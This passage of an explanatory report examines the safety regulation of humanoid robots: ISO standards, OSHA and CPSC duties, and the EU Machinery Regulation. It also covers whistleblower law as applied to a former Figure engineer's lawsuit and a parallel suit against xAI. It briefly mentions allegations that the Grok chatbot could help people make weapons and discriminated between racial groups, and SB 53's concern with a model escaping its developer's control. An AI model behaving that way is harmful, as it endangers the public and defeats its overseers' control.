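A certified layer around the workspace avoids some of this. Ding and colleagues could assess everything in their cell up to the point where the stop command left the controller. If people are far enough away, a fall damages only the robot. Factories can keep people at that distance with fences and light curtains, but this isn't possible in a kitchen, so a home humanoid needs either a posture it can reach quickly and hold without power, or balancing software with an established failure rate.

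### What the standards cover

ISO 10218 does not solve this because, as Ding and colleagues point out, it assumes that a machine is safe once it has stopped or lost power. Its Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats a robot as an incomplete machine until someone gives it a tool and a task. That suits an arm that a factory installs for one job better than a humanoid that its maker sells for many jobs.

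ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots, applies to robots outside industry. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that people wear and robots that carry people. A home humanoid fits best in the first category, but the standard is about a decade older than the neural networks that now control such a robot's whole body.

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced. The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers machines on legs or wheels, with any number of arms, in workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. It deals with the robot itself, and a second part will deal with the robot's use in a particular application. The draft excludes robots whose travel a human operator controls entirely. It also excludes household robots, for which it refers readers to standards such as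 ISO 13482. It would therefore cover a Figure robot walking by itself around a car plant, but not in a living room.

The work began before Gruendel sued. A notice from the British trade association MTA, *ISO/NP 25785-1 link to new work item proposal*, gives 12 April 2025 as the deadline for comments on the proposal, three months before his impact test and seven before the lawsuit. Working Group 12 of ISO's robotics committee is drafting the standard. Novanta, which supplies robot components, confirms in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that it takes part. Companies with a commercial interest usually help write consensus standards because they have much of the expertise. American experts contribute through a national group run by the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the robot industry's trade body. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European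 version that began in January 2026.

In June 2026 the draft was at stage 30.20, when committee members comment on it. A standard then normally goes through a wider vote by national standards bodies and a final approval, which together often take more than a year.

China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect in April 2027, with a recommended top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. Like the requirements in the three ISO standards, this is a safety measure, whereas tests of walking speed or towel folding measure performance. The lower speed makes stopping easier, because a robot that needs 1.1 seconds to stop would travel at most 55 centimetres. Even at 0.5 m/s, though, the 5 kg arm would strike a forehead with a force of about 295 N, more than twice the pain limit.

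## Who must check the robot, and who may warn about it

No US agency has to approve a humanoid robot before people work beside it or buy it. The results of safety tests like Gruendel's normally stay inside the company. Outsiders learn of a bad result only if the company publishes it, a court case or an inspection reveals it, or an employee speaks up.

### In a factory

A robot in a US workplace comes under the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, or a state agency that takes its place. California, where Figure is based, and South Carolina, where Figure 02 worked at the BMW plant, run their own programmes, which must be at least as effective as the federal one.

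OSHA has no specific standards for the robotics industry. Inspectors can use general rules on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance. For other dangers, they rely on the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA must show that employees faced such a hazard, that the employer or its industry recognised it, and that a feasible measure would have reduced it.

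Gruendel's messages could help an inspector with two of these points by showing that Figure's executives knew of the hazard and that barriers and a certified emergency stop are feasible. Consensus standards can also be evidence of what an industry recognises, although OSHA stresses that they are not its regulations. The agency's own manual on industrial robots is not a rule either, but inspectors may base a citation on it, according to *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, a note by the law firm Orr & Reno.

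An OSHA inspector can cite a hazard before it injures anyone, and an employee can ask for an inspection. But the agency has seldom used the general duty clause this way for robots. In a presentation to the robot industry, OSHA counted two citations under the clause from 2020 to 2022 that referred to robot standards. Both followed deaths, one of a worker who was in a robot's automated path and the other of a worker whom a robot pinned against a guardrail. The count excludes any robot cases that inspectors handled under the ordinary machine rules.

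California also requires every employer to have a written injury prevention programme, with procedures for finding hazards and investigating accidents. If Figure had no formal safety procedures, as Gruendel alleges, it may have broken this rule regardless of how safe its robots were.

### In a home

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees most household goods in the US but has no general power to approve them before sale. A manufacturer must report to the commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the information is unclear, the company can normally take up to ten working days to investigate first.

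An internal impact test could trigger the duty even if no one has been injured. But a powerful arm is not automatically a defect, just as a sharp blade is not a defect in a kitchen knife. The company would have to consider how likely the arm is to hit someone in ordinary use. If the commission finds a substantial hazard, it can negotiate a recall or order one after a hearing. It can also go to court over an imminent danger.

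These rules apply to consumer products already on the market. Figure 02 was an industrial robot, and Adcock has said that sales to consumers must wait, so Figure probably had no duty to report the July 2025 test to the CPSC. The same is probably true of its trials in rented homes, where workplace law protects Figure's staff but not visitors.

Congress has not closed these gaps. As of May 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills, listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

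### The European check

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and requires an outside check of some machines before sale. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that manufacturers can still assess most machines themselves, but six categories need an independent body. Two of the six concern machine learning and cover safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. The independent body has to check only that system, not the whole robot.

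A safety function reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A learned vision system that detects people and slows the robot would perform one. If a light curtain and a simple controller do that job, and the learned policy only folds towels, the manufacturer may be able to do its own assessment of the robot. Balance is harder to classify. If an emergency stop relies on the balancing network to keep the robot from falling on someone, that network arguably performs a safety function too.

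The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) thinks the term covers much more than many engineers assume. On a narrow reading, it covers only systems that keep learning after sale, which would exclude a network that stays fixed between updates. The regulation's preamble supports this reading by exempting software "incapable of learning or evolving". But the preamble also justifies the outside check on the grounds that these systems are opaque and depend on data, which is also true of a fixed network. A broad reading that includes fixed networks fits the purpose of the check better, though a manufacturer could reasonably argue for the narrow one until a court decides.

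Two exclusions matter for humanoids. The regulation does not cover household appliances that already fall under EU laws on electrical or radio equipment, and a home humanoid with Wi-Fi might count as one. It would then not need this outside check, even though nobody can put a fence around a robot in a home. The regulation also excludes machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories, so a test like Gruendel's on an early prototype might stay private in Europe too. But a manufacturer must comply before it puts its own robot to work, even if it never sells one.

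The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would have added a second set of duties. Plasticportal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* reports that the German machine makers' association VDMA called this burdensome double regulation. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved machinery out of the Act's main rules for high-risk AI. The European Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

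Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the result a "two-year limbo". That is only partly fair, because the same amendment set August 2028 as the starting date for high-risk AI in other regulated products as well. The greater risk is that the new requirements turn out weak or late. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, also concludes that their effect will depend on the exact text. According to IBF Solutions, industry representatives had also asked to delay the Machinery Regulation's own requirements on AI and cybersecurity, but in August 2026 EUROGIP still gave January 2027 as their starting date.

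### Whether the US needs new rules

Robotics 24/7's *OSHA and Robotics* argues that general machine rules already cover industrial robots and that there is little need for special ones without a substantial record of harm. The record for humanoids is thin, but this is weak evidence that they are safe because few of them have worked near the public so far.

Liability also gives companies a reason to be careful, since someone injured by a defective robot can sue the manufacturer. This incentive is weaker when the injured person works for the manufacturer. In the US, workers' compensation pays injured employees without proof of fault, and in exchange they generally cannot sue their employer for negligence. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gave the people closest to Figure's prototypes less protection than it would give a future customer.

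A better objection is that early rules can lock companies into one design. If OSHA had required every robot to cut its power in an emergency, a balancing robot would have had to fall over to comply. But this is an argument against rules that prescribe a design. If companies instead had to measure impact forces and stopping distances and give the results to a regulator, engineers could still choose how to improve them. This duty would have drawbacks, including paperwork and some loss of secrecy. The tests would also have to be compulsory, or companies could avoid bad results by not testing.

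### What Gruendel has to prove

Without such a duty, a regulator may learn of a bad test only if an employee is willing to risk their job. According to DDG, Gruendel's claims rest on sections 1102.5 and 98.6 of California's Labor Code and on a court-made rule against firings that violate public policy.

Section 1102.5 protects employees who disclose suspected breaches of the law. A court would take the claim in four steps:

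1. Gruendel must have told someone with authority over him, or with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Messages to Adcock and Edelberg should qualify, and it does not matter that safety warnings were part of his job.
2. He must have had reasonable cause to believe that his information showed a breach of a law or regulation.
3. He must show that it is more likely than not that his disclosure was a contributing factor in the dismissal.
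4. Figure can then escape liability only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

The second step may be his hardest, because a warning that a robot is dangerous is not automatically a warning that the company is breaking the law. The lack of rules for robots therefore weakens the position of employees as well as inspectors. A breach of an ISO contact limit would not be enough by itself, because the standard is voluntary. He would have a stronger argument if he cited the general duty to keep a workplace safe, California's rule on written safety programmes, or fraud against investors.

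He does not have to be right about the law. *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)* (Ettinger, 2025) describes a December 2025 appeal ruling about a worker who accused his employer of breaking the Equal Pay Act. The Act covers pay gaps based on sex, race or ethnicity, and his complaint involved none of these. The court held that a reasonable belief that the employer had broken the law was enough, even if that belief was mistaken.

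The third and fourth steps come from section 1102.6. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that they govern these cases. Lawson, a paint salesman, said PPG fired him for reporting a scheme to mis-tint slow-selling paint, while PPG said he had missed his sales targets. Under the older federal test, an employee had to show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, a law firm's guide for employers, concludes that the ruling makes these claims harder for employers to defend against. Gruendel could win even if Figure was sincerely unhappy with his work, as long as his warnings also contributed to his firing and Figure cannot prove it would have fired him without them.

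Section 98.6 also helps him. If an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer rebuts it. He was dismissed on 2 September 2025, so the period goes back to 4 June. It includes his messages after the July test and his August complaints, but not his warnings from 2024.

DDG does not list section 6310, which protects complaints about unsafe working conditions and seems to fit his warnings about danger to staff. Employees often plead it alongside section 1102.5, as in cases before the Santa Barbara County Superior Court (2025) and the Sonoma County Superior Court (2026). It can also protect someone who has not complained yet. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) cites a 2004 ruling for a worker whose employer fired her for fear that she would report safety violations. But section 6310 concerns employee safety, so it would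 offer less protection for a warning about danger to future customers.

The public policy claim must rest on a fundamental policy that the state has set out in its constitution, a statute or a regulation, and workplace safety qualifies. For this claim, Gruendel must show that his warnings were a substantial motivating reason for his dismissal, not just a contributing factor.

The timing of the dismissal is good evidence for the third step. The favourable review makes it harder for Figure to rely on older complaints about his work. A jury that hears two different reasons for the dismissal may also conclude that neither was the real reason.

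A documented performance problem could answer all of this. Figure's best evidence would be written criticism or missed deadlines from before the July test, or messages showing that it had already decided to let him go. Criticism that first appears after his warnings would be much weaker evidence. If Figure relies on the change in direction, proof that it abolished his post and did not soon replace him would help. Relying on complaints that he was slowing the company down would be riskier, because if he did so by insisting on safety measures, that reason is hardly independent of his warnings.

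### Laws for people who warn about AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety employees at frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law covers reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also have certain causes, such as help with making weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control.

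SB 53 would not have helped Gruendel. Figure dismissed him before the law took effect, Helix is almost certainly far too small to be covered, and a robot fracturing one person's skull falls far below the law's threshold for harm. A flaw that made thousands of robots dangerous might injure more than 50 people in total, but probably not in a single incident.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, would suit him much better. It covers violations of law and failures to respond to substantial dangers that AI may pose to public safety, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It sets no minimum model size. Employees and contractors would need to show only good faith, not that anyone had broken the law, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for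 Tech Workers*.

A robot-safety engineer could therefore probably use the bill, at least for warnings about robots meant for homes. Figure might argue that a danger confined to its own laboratory is not a danger to the public. Employees could complain to the Labor Department and sue if it did not act, and remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But the bill has not advanced since May 2025. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed it in its first Senate committee in June 2026.

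In the EU, an engineer in Gruendel's position could rely on the 2019 whistleblower directive, without needing a law about AI. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU product safety law, including the rules on machinery. Once they show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. The directive sets no 90-day limit on this shift in the burden of proof.

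### The parallel case against xAI

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued the company in a California state court on 9 June 2026. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) contains the same three claims as Gruendel's, plus two more, for unfair competition and breach of good faith. Kim alleges that he warned for months that xAI's chatbot, Grok, could help people make weapons and discriminated between racial groups.

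The pattern is similar. xAI promoted Kim in December 2024. In August 2025 he reported discrimination to the legal department in writing, and on Friday 12 September he briefed Musk. The following Monday, in the week of a planned presentation, co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him and said the safety project was "not working out". Kim alleges that xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, objected by phone during the meeting and later told him that Ba kept changing his reasons.

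If Hendrycks confirms this, Kim will have a witness to his dismissal. No public account mentions such a witness for Gruendel. Gruendel's legal ground is more straightforward, because employers have a clear duty to protect staff from dangerous machines. Kim relies partly on a federal ban on giving weapons instructions to people known to be planning violence, and partly on a California statement of principle that AI should not discriminate. It is less clear that a chatbot's tendencies breach either, but Kim, like Gruendel, needs only a reasonable belief that the law was broken.

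Kim does not invoke SB 53, which California's governor signed two weeks after Kim was dismissed. Someone at xAI who gave the same warnings about weapons today could probably use it, but Gruendel's successor at Figure would still have to rely on the general laws that Gruendel is using.
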